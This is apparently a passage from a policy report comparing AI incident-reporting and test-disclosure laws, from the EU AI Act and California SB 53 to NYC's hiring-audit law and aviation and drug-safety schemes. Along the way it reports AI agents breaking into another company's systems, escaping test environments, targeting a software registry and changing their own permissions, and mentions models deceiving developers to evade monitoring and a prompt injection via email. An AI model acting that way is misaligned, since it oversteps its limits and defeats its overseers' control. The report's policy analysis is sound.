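These developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

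- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

Only the deception rule can apply before anyone has been harmed, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. The law counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

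Reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymised, combined summary each year. The reports themselves are exempt from public-records requests. The office must also accept reports from the public, so a hospital employee could submit one, but a missing allergy would not meet the definition.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the beginning of 2027, shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Fischer and Presta describe the two laws' definitions as essentially the same as California's, and say that no AI "breakout" (an agent escaping its test environment) has clearly met the reporting threshold so far. A shorter deadline won't make more incidents reportable unless the definitions change too.

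No federal law imposes a general duty to disclose AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the existing laws that might apply to an AI failure. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people whose personal information has leaked, and federal laws add similar duties in health care and finance. But a company that discovers alarming behavior in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if there has been no data breach, effect on investors or harm to consumers, and no industry rule applies. A bill in Congress would require developers to tell the authorities when a model behaves dangerously, for instance by trying to avoid human supervision.

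In October 2026, the White House demanded that AI developers immediately report incidents involving government systems. This put political pressure on a handful of companies but did not create a statute. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that there was still no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts.

Federal action could also weaken the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order cannot repeal those laws by itself, although Congress could override them. At the end of November 2026, Fischer and Presta still expected the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on schedule.

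### Crash reports from automated vehicles

One federal scheme applies to organisations that use automated systems as well as those that make them, and it covers crashes that injure no one. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which a vehicle's automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies had five days to report severe crashes, such as those in which someone died, an airbag opened or the vehicle hit a pedestrian. They also had to file monthly reports on milder crashes of self-driving vehicles if the crash was likely to have caused more than $1,000 of damage.

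NHTSA's first summaries, published in June 2022, covered roughly ten months. Companies had reported 130 crashes involving self-driving vehicles, 108 of them without injury. A law that required reports only of serious injuries would have missed most of these. Companies also reported 392 crashes involving cars with driver assistance, which leaves a human driver responsible. Tesla accounted for 273 of those crashes.

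Tesla's share does not show that its cars were more dangerous. NHTSA warned that it had no figures for how many equipped vehicles each company had on the road or how far they had driven, so the counts cannot be converted into crash rates. Tesla also learned of crashes through data its cars send automatically, while some other manufacturers relied on customer complaints. A manufacturer with poor monitoring could therefore obey the order fully and still appear safer than Tesla.

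NHTSA publishes individual crash records, which is more than any of the new AI laws require. But companies can ask it to withhold the software version, whether the vehicle was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has routinely had the written accounts withheld. Another operator would want these details to work out whether its own vehicles had the same fault.

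Some of this would work poorly for hospital paperwork. The people involved in a crash know that it happened, and there is a damaged vehicle and often a police report, whereas someone would notice a line missing from a discharge summary only by comparing the summary with the patient's record.

### The schemes compared

The table includes the American rule on medical devices, which is older than the AI laws and also places duties on hospitals.

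| Scheme | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Who receives it | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | National authority, or the AI Office for some systems built on the provider's own model | No duty to publish |
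| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployers of high-risk systems | A serious incident, or reason to suspect an unreasonable risk | Immediately for an incident (24 hours in the draft guidance); without undue delay for a risk | The provider and the national authority; importers or distributors in some cases | No duty to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office | No duty to publish |
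| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised summary |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | Unclear |
| US securities rules | Public companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after deciding that it does | Investors, through a public filing | The filing itself |
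| US medical-device rule | Manufacturers and hospitals | A death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, 10 working days for hospitals | Food and Drug Administration, the manufacturer, or both | A searchable database of reports |
| Automated-vehicle order (2025 version) | Named manufacturers and operators | A crash with automation on shortly before impact | Five days, or monthly for milder crashes | NHTSA | Crash records, with some details withheld |

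None of these schemes requires the reporting organisation to say how many times it used or tested the system. Even if every company complied fully, the authorities could count failures but would need other data to calculate failure rates.

### The dropped allergy under each rule

The hypothetical hospital is American, so European law would not bind it. Even in the EU, the omission would not be a serious incident, because it led to no harm. The hospital's summary tool might also not count as high-risk, since drafting hospital paperwork is not one of the Act's listed purposes. Article 55 could apply only to the developer of the underlying model, and only if a serious incident had occurred.

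The state laws do not apply because the hospital is not a frontier developer and nothing close to catastrophic happened. The securities rule and the breach-notification laws concern cybersecurity and leaked data, and this test exposed no data. They would matter if the AI assistant from the earlier example had followed a hidden instruction in an email and sent patients' records to a stranger. If the hospital had only shown in a sealed test that this could happen, it would still have nothing to report.

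Medical-device law comes closest to catching the allergy omission. In the United States, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it has hurt nobody. The omission fits that description well. A hospital must report only deaths and serious injuries linked to a device and can choose whether to report malfunctions. If the hospital told the manufacturer about a malfunction, the manufacturer might have to tell the regulator. These rules apply only if the tool counts as a medical device, and software that drafts documents for a doctor to check may not.

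EU device law also covers near misses, because its definition of a serious incident includes events that "might have led" to serious harm. For AI medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act limits the Act's own reporting duty to breaches of fundamental rights and leaves injuries and near misses to device law. These devices therefore face a wider reporting rule for dangers to health than high-risk systems covered by the AI Act alone.

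In nearly every case, then, the hospital has no duty to report. A rough calculation shows how much warning is lost by waiting for harm. Suppose, as before, that the tool drops an allergy once in 5,000 summaries and that 200 hospitals each discharge 20,000 patients a year. That makes about 800 faulty summaries a year. If one in 100 of these led to a serious allergic reaction, a figure chosen only for illustration, only about eight a year would be reportable under a rule like Article 73. On average, the first reaction would come after about a month and a half of use, whereas the hospitals' tests could have revealed the fault before anyone used the tool.

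Even the eight reactions might go unreported. A patient could go to a different hospital, where staff would treat the reaction without knowing that an AI system had written the summary. The deadlines in these laws generally start when an organisation becomes aware of the incident or decides that it matters, and nobody there would link the reaction to the AI system.

In the Medicare breach, OpenAI took 29 days to tell the Australian agency after documenting the incident. A 15-day deadline would have cut that delay by two weeks, and a 72-hour deadline by 26 days. Neither would have shortened the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI knew about the incident. California's law also would not have sent the report to Australia, because it requires companies to report to a state office in California.

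### Hugging Face in California and Brussels

When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. It sounds like the sort of event these laws are meant to capture, but it probably fell short because nobody died or was injured, which rules out most of the statute's definition. Under the rest of the definition, officials would have had to find that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

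OpenAI did notify the AI Office in Brussels. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The inquiry also covers Anthropic, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes it as the first test of how the EU's AI rules are enforced.

Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had any duty to notify. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably did not cover it, since the attack did not cause death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents,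 but they are not binding. A company that accepted the guidelines would report such an attack, while one that relied on the Act's wording might not.

The Act may also miss failures during tests, because it generally does not apply to testing a model before it goes on the market. This exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, so it is debatable whether it covers an agent that begins in a sealed environment and ends up on someone else's servers. A deployer's test of a product already on sale is a simpler case, because the exemption is for models and systems that have not yet been released.

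OpenAI's other incidents show how much the company's own interpretation matters. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had targeted in May. Independent security researchers revealed the episode in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the more serious allegation. OpenAI also did not report an episode in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

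Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report, and suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty fairly narrowly. That reading may be correct, since neither episode obviously caused any of the listed harms. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems incident, was in contact with the company and had received no formal report. Still, the AI Office cannot easily compare similar cases if each company decides which ones to report.

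### What wider duties would change

GovAI's September 2026 brief, written by Zaheed Kara, makes seven recommendations. The two that would widen the law most would require reports of near misses and include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Together they would probably bring the Hugging Face attack under California's law and remove much of the uncertainty under EU law.

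Three others concern finding out what happened. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which EU law does not currently require. It wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, so that a company that finds an intruder in its systems knows whom to contact. It also wants the law to specify which data developers must keep, which would help when incidents are discovered late. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, for example, by searching old records.

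The remaining two changes concern what happens after a report. Governments would test safe-harbour arrangements, which limit how a report can be used against the company that files it. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, with follow-up to ensure they do, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. Sharing lessons may be the most valuable change for outsiders, because under current EU rules a provider can report an incident to the AI Office without any other company learning from it.

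GovAI's seven proposals are sensible for the problem it set out to solve, but its brief is about frontier developers. Even if governments adopted all seven, the hospital could still keep its log private. To change that, lawmakers would also have to extend the reporting duty to deployers, or at least require deployers to tell providers about dangerous faults that have not yet hurt anyone. The vehicle order and the medical-device rule show that a law can impose duties on a product's users, though both deal with events that are easier to recognise than most AI errors.

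### Would authorities drown in reports?

The Commission raises this objection in its draft guidance. It defends the focus on serious incidents as a filter because authorities could otherwise receive a flow of reports that require no action. The number of possible reports is large. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, mentions one account of tens of thousands of incidents in which AI developers' models misbehaved in ways similar to the Hugging Face attack. Those incidents come from a few companies, and there are thousands of deployers.

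The number of reports would depend mostly on how the law defines a reportable fault. If the 200 hospitals had to report only faults that could kill or seriously injure a patient, they would file about 12 reports of the dropped allergy from their initial tests. If they had to report every kind of error and each found 20, the authorities would receive 4,000 reports about a single product, most of them trivial. Article 73 would require national authorities to take appropriate measures on each one within seven days, so simply lowering the Act's threshold would be a mistake.

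A better arrangement could follow the vehicle order, which requires quick reports for severe events and monthly reports for the rest. Hospitals could periodically report how many dangerous faults of each type they found and how many cases they tested, and give a full account only of new or especially serious faults. That would be less work than writing up every failure separately, and it would allow fault rates to be calculated, which the existing schemes do not.

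Many reports may also have the same cause. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that the recent failures in AI developers' tests resulted from faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. He also argues that Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime. If he is right about the cause, an authority with a hundred similar reports would have one problem to address, and the repetition would help it see how common that problem was.

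### Would companies test less?

A duty that begins when an organisation learns of a fault gives it a reason not to look. The strength of that incentive depends on how much a typical test would oblige it to report. Let *v* be the value of a test to the hospital, *t* its cost, *k* the number of reportable faults it can expect to find and *c* the burden of each report. Leaving aside any benefit from reporting, the hospital has a selfish reason to run the test if

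*v* > *t* + *kc*.

In the earlier example, a report cost $20,000. A hospital with 300 cases has a 5.8% chance of finding the dropped allergy, so a duty to report it adds only about $1,200 to the expected cost of the test, which is unlikely to deter anyone from testing. If the law covered every minor mistake and the hospital expected to find 20, the added cost would be $400,000, and the hospital might well try the tool informally for a week instead. A narrow definition of dangerous faults and a short form would therefore avoid discouraging tests and save the authorities time.

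Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI. The closest evidence is again the cybersecurity interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues, in which legal risk seemed to affect what companies wrote down more than whether they tested. A new reporting duty might therefore leave the number of tests about the same but make the records vaguer. Organisations might use fewer phrases like "could cause serious injury", which would show they knew they had something to report.

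GovAI's proposal on preserving data would make this harder for frontier developers, but a deployer that never recorded its results would have nothing to preserve. To avoid rewarding ignorance, a law must also require deployers to run certain tests and keep the results.

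## Laws that make deployers publish their own test results

Most incident-reporting laws apply only after harm occurs. A few laws instead require deployers to test a system and publish something about the test, even if the system has caused no harm. New York City's Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, goes further than most of these by requiring employers to post the results themselves. It took effect in July 2023, and *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

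### What employers have to do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. Under the law and the rules the city adopted to implement it, they may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must have no significant financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these, but doesn't have to cover age or disability.

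The employer then posts a summary on the jobs section of its website and keeps it there until six months after it last used the tool. The summary gives the number of applicants in each group, so readers get the denominator that incident reports leave out. An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

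### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, so the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. That just meets the four-fifths guideline, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer can post a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

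Missing data on applicants' sex or race can change these ratios considerably. Suppose another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The audit reports their number but leaves them out of the calculation. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, giving a ratio of 0.67. If it advanced them all, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of published audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. When they made the same worst-case assumption for each group, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is deliberately extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when they divided the missing applicants among groups in the same proportions as the known ones.

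When a group is small, one more selection can change its ratio substantially. In one of the city's examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some misleading figures, but the smallest groups often get no figure as a result.

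Some tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's, but the audit's ratio is still 1.

### How many employers posted an audit

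In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and the required notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that recruit Cornell University students, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. Before drawing the sample, the researchers had also added employers whose audits they had already found to the list, which would tend to raise the share of employers with audits.

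The other 95% did not necessarily all break the law. Some may not have used an automated hiring tool. Others may have been unaware of the law, been waiting for an auditor, posted the audit where the students couldn't find it, or decided to withhold a completed audit.

Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, mainly because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that bases 60% of its decision on the tool's score and 40% on an interview has to publish an audit, but an employer that uses the same tool with the weights reversed doesn't.

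When the researchers contacted employers to check their results, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them, which may well have been true. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a violation rate because nobody knows how many employers the law covers.

### What the published audits contain

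Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and had found 116 of them, in 44 reports, by November 2024. The city had no central collection, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers had 25 reports from 2023 and could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of them.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. Some of these audits used applicant scores from a random number generator, so they did not measure how the tool treats people.

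The rules also let an auditor combine records from several employers that use the same tool. An employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own records, but readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the results. Several companies appeared to have posted results from the same analysis. Combining records helps to measure small groups but, as with pymetrics, it can hide positions where a tool does much worse.

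### Who checks the audits

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the right department. City officials reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

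Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published an audit. The review could therefore find bad audits, but it did not cover the much larger number of employers that had posted none. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

The city told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to handle complaints better and examine audits more closely, but it declined to set up a process for finding violators that nobody has complained about. This is a serious gap because rejected applicants usually cannot tell that an employer used an unaudited tool.

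The department has become more aggressive overall in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who brought an emphasis on enforcement from the Federal Trade Commission. This could lead to more action on hiring tools, but it doesn't show that the department has started looking for employers that failed to post a required audit.

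### What other laws make public

Under other disclosure laws, the public mostly learns that a deployer uses AI or has assessed it, but doesn't see test results. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect in January 2026 ban discriminatory uses of AI and require employers to give notice that they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires some deployers of high-risk systems to write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They must describe who could be affected, what could go wrong and how people will supervise the system, and then notify the national authority. The assessment is a forecast, and a deployer can complete it without measuring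 any errors.

The Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems. Providers register their products, and public authorities that use them add a summary of their assessment's findings. Private deployers, such as banks, have no such duty. The public is unlikely to learn much from either measure before the postponed rules on AI with listed purposes start in December 2027.

Colorado's 2024 AI law took a similar approach. It required deployers to complete regular impact assessments and keep them on file, and to post a general statement on their websites. Legislators have since changed the law, so the 2024 text is an example of how to design such a duty but not a reliable guide to what Colorado deployers must do today.

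US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of how they use AI, with exceptions for areas such as national security. A researcher can use an inventory to find out which agency to ask about a system, but if the entry records only that the agency tested the system, the researcher can't learn how often it failed. New York City publishes a similar list of its own agencies' algorithmic tools. City & State (2026) reports that the list relies on agencies to report their own tools, and that the latest edition, in March, contained a record number. Agencies could be using more tools or reporting them more thoroughly.

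| Measure | Who has the duty | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Results: selection or scoring rates, impact ratios and numbers of applicants |
| Illinois amendments | Employers | No test results; employers give notice that they use AI |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | Nothing directly; the authority is notified |
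| EU database | Providers, and public authorities as deployers | That a system exists and, for most public authorities, a summary of the assessment |
| Colorado's 2024 text | Deployers of high-risk systems | A general statement about systems and risk management |
| US federal inventories | Federal agencies | What the AI is for and, for some uses, whether the agency tested it |

### Does a duty to publish discourage testing?

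An employer that expects to have to publish a bad result may decide not to test, or may publish only good results. Employers in New York have a strong reason to do either, because a low impact ratio on a company's website is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue it. A lawyer quoted in Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* warned that litigators and competitors could collect the published figures. Fines for a single continuing violation could in theory reach about $547,500 a year, but with so little enforcement, the expected cost of not publishing has been far lower.

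Some evidence suggests that employers have withheld results. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, although the employer may have stopped using the tool in the city. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while auditors in the interviews thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short.

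In Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers clearly don't publish only passes. This is more compatible than it seems with the lower rate among the 386 ratios, which came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, about half of reports that size would contain at least one low ratio.

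The 53% figure also doesn't rule out selective publication. If employers with a low ratio were half as likely to publish as the rest, about 69% of all audits would have a low ratio. Nobody knows whether they are less likely to publish, because nobody has counted the unpublished audits.

Clients who paid for an audit and then withheld it had still tested their tools, so the interviews are evidence that the duty discourages publication. This fits the findings from cybersecurity. The duty may even increase private testing. After the Comptroller's report, DLA Piper suggested that employers consider having outside lawyers conduct a privileged review of their existing audits. An employer that followed this advice would hold a second set of findings, beyond those on its website, that it hoped to keep out of court.

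Some employers respond by giving up the tool. One told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, but used them elsewhere. This helped applicants only if the people who replaced the tool were less biased than it was, and employers do not have to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

To find out whether the law increased or reduced testing overall, researchers would need to know how many employers tested their tools before 2023, and no such count seems to exist. Measuring how many audits stay private would be easier. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditing firms. The city could ask each firm how many audits it had completed, without asking for clients' names, and compare the total with the number published.

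A similar law could require each hospital to test its discharge-summary tool every year and publish the number of cases and missing allergies. If all 200 hypothetical hospitals complied, anyone could add up the results and find about 12 failures in 60,000 runs. If only 5% published, as in Wright and colleagues' sample, the 10 hospitals would have 3,000 runs between them and a 55% chance of reporting no failures. Lawmakers would also have to know in advance that missing allergies were worth counting. New York could prescribe a formula because regulators had been comparing selection rates for decades, but the hospital discovered its problem by reading drafts.

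## Confidential reporting through a trusted third party

New York's law requires employers to publish results under their own names, and few have done so. Organisations would be less exposed if they reported confidentially to a trusted third party, which would collect reports from many organisations, remove their identities and publish the combined findings. Aviation and medicine have used such schemes for decades. AI has several partial versions, but few suit a hospital that has logged its own AI tests.

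### From a test log to a public warning

To report the dropped allergy, the hypothetical hospital's staff would state on a form which product and version they were using, what the patient's record looked like, what the draft left out, how many cases they tested and how they chose them. Long forms put people off. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Recipients wanted enough detail to act on, while senders wanted less work.

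An analyst then checks the report with the person who sent it. The hospital never found out whether the model or its own software had dropped the allergy, so the analyst might ask the hospital to paste the record into the model by hand and try again. The analyst has to understand both hospital records and language models, and be able to reach the reporter. In an anonymous scheme, where even the recipient doesn't know who sent the report, the analyst may be unable to ask follow-up questions. A confidential scheme allows them, but the reporter has to trust the recipient with their name. Three of the 12 channels accept anonymous reports.

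The analyst next removes the names of the hospital, its staff and the patient, but this may not be enough to hide them. If the published version gives one of five regions, one of three hospital sizes and one of four versions of record software, there are 60 possible combinations, or about three hospitals per combination if there are 200 hospitals. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, recommends replacing written accounts with categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. This loses detail, but if only the software version were published, each category would contain about 50 hospitals, and other hospitals could still check whether they use the same version.

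To make reports comparable, the analyst also assigns each one a code from a shared list, such as "omission of safety-critical information". If a colleague codes a similar case as "data-transfer error", a search for either code will miss one of them. To measure how often analysts disagree, the scheme can have two of them code the same sample separately.

Giving each hospital a code number helps analysts avoid counting two nurses' reports of the same draft as two failures. But somebody has to keep the list that links codes to hospitals, and a court could order them to hand it over. Destroying the list protects the hospitals, but then analysts can't match next year's reports to this year's.

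The third party can publish a warning based on one well-checked report, but to calculate a failure rate it also needs results from evaluations that found no problems. The warning has to name the product, because a warning about "a summary tool" would be of little use. Naming the product also identifies the supplier, which may dispute the finding or threaten to sue. A sensible scheme would show the supplier the evidence and give it a short deadline to reply, but would not wait for its agreement, because some warnings would then never appear.

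### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation, but it has NASA run its Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and close calls. NASA cannot fine them, and its staff remove identifying details before releasing a report. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the system has received over two million reports since 1975, including information that no other source provided. With some exceptions, the FAA may not use the reports in enforcement. It also waives the fine or suspension for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless the case involves a crime, an accident or recent violations by the same person.

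*Beyond Training* (2026) attributes much of aviation's success to keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate. According to the paper, when the same body plays several of these roles, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. Separation and confidentiality don't guarantee that anyone will take part. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

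One likely reason for the difference is that a pilot can report alone and may avoid a penalty by doing so. A doctor who notices a missing allergy in a test has broken no rule, so she has no penalty to avoid by reporting it.

### Drug safety

Doctors, patients and drug companies send regulators reports of suspected side effects, a practice called spontaneous reporting. Regulators usually don't know how many people took the drug without trouble, so they compare the mix of complaints about one drug with the mix for all the others. In this invented example, liver injury makes up 3% of the reports about Drug A and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs:

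| | Liver injury | Other side effects | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Dividing one share by the other gives a proportional reporting ratio of 6. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests chance is an unlikely explanation. The ratio does not measure risk. If Drug A caused ten times as many side effects of every kind, the top row would read 300, 9,700 and 10,000, and the ratio would still be 6. A news story about liver injury could also raise the ratio without any change in the drug.

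Most side effects are never reported to the regulator. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% went unreported. This doesn't change the ratio if every kind of side effect is equally likely to go unreported, because all the numbers in the table shrink by the same proportion. But rare failures may not be reported at all. If the 12 hospitals that saw a dropped allergy reported it at the median rate in those drug studies, they would send fewer than one report between them on average, with a 48% chance of sending none.

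*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls adverse-event reporting a critical first step toward using data to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. Drug regulators' experience suggests that voluntary reports are good for raising suspicions, but that someone then has to test those suspicions with a proper study.

### Why AI failures are harder to pool

Drug A stays the same from year to year, but a supplier may update an AI product every month. Suppose all 12 hospitals report the dropped allergy, one a month, each using a newer version than the last. Every version then has only one report, so a rule that requires three would never trigger an investigation. Combining reports across versions would reveal the pattern, but investigators might then blame a version in which the supplier had fixed the fault.

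Each hospital's prompts and software also affect the results. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) notes that problems can arise when someone updates the data, retrains the model or responds to an earlier incident. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and where the user was. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box.

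There is also no agreed vocabulary. Two presentations at a May 2026 workshop held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offered conflicting definitions. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) uses a working definition of "AI-induced incident" that requires the system to have caused harm, which would exclude the dropped allergy. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* (Garris) would include it, because its definition covers any event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses.

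The definition of an incident makes a large difference to how much people can learn from a reporting scheme. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents had done no harm. A scheme that accepted only reports of harm would exclude such incidents.

The wider definition comes from a draft international standard that Garris edits. It lists 36 pieces of information that an incident report should contain, such as the type of harm and the system involved, and builds on a list of 29 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). At the time of the workshop it was a working draft, with a target date of October 2027. A finished standard would make hospitals' reports easier to combine, but by design it does not specify which incidents an organisation should report, or to whom.

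Aviation also had advantages that the AI industry lacks. Labor unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary schemes, but AI companies have almost no unions. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to disclose technical details that investigators might need. The FAA's close working relationship with airlines could look like regulatory capture if a government copied it with AI companies. These differences matter less for hospitals, which have little commercial reason to hide a supplier's faults from each other.

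### Reporting to the US government

The newest official channel comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, from preparation to reporting. The last three are coordinating with the people affected, notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

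The practices cover control incidents, in which an agent oversteps its operator's limits without being told to, whether or not this affects anyone outside the organisation. A near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one. If a hospital tells an agent to draft appointment letters and the agent changes its own permissions so that it can send them, that would probably be a control incident. If a security setting blocked the attempt, it would probably be a near miss.

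The definition excludes actions that an attacker directs. In the earlier example of an instruction hidden in an email, the agencies would not treat the agent's behavior as the primary cause, although the leak of patients' records could still be a cybersecurity incident. This exclusion and the requirement for uninstructed action together leave out much of what a hospital, bank or law firm would find in its own tests.

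The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents working for long periods with little supervision, but added that the practices "may also apply to deployers". In its press release, the NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations using such systems to adopt them. As Hoefer describes the practices, an organisation should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did, analyse the root cause and report the lessons, which few hospitals could do in full.

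The three agencies do not decide whether a hospital's AI product can stay on the market, which gives them some of NASA's advantage. But a voluntary report could still attract attention from other parts of the government. Hoefer reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has put a senior defense official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a way for AI developers to flag incidents to federal officials. Developers may find it hard to report candidly through a government channel meant for learning while another part of the government demands immediate disclosure.

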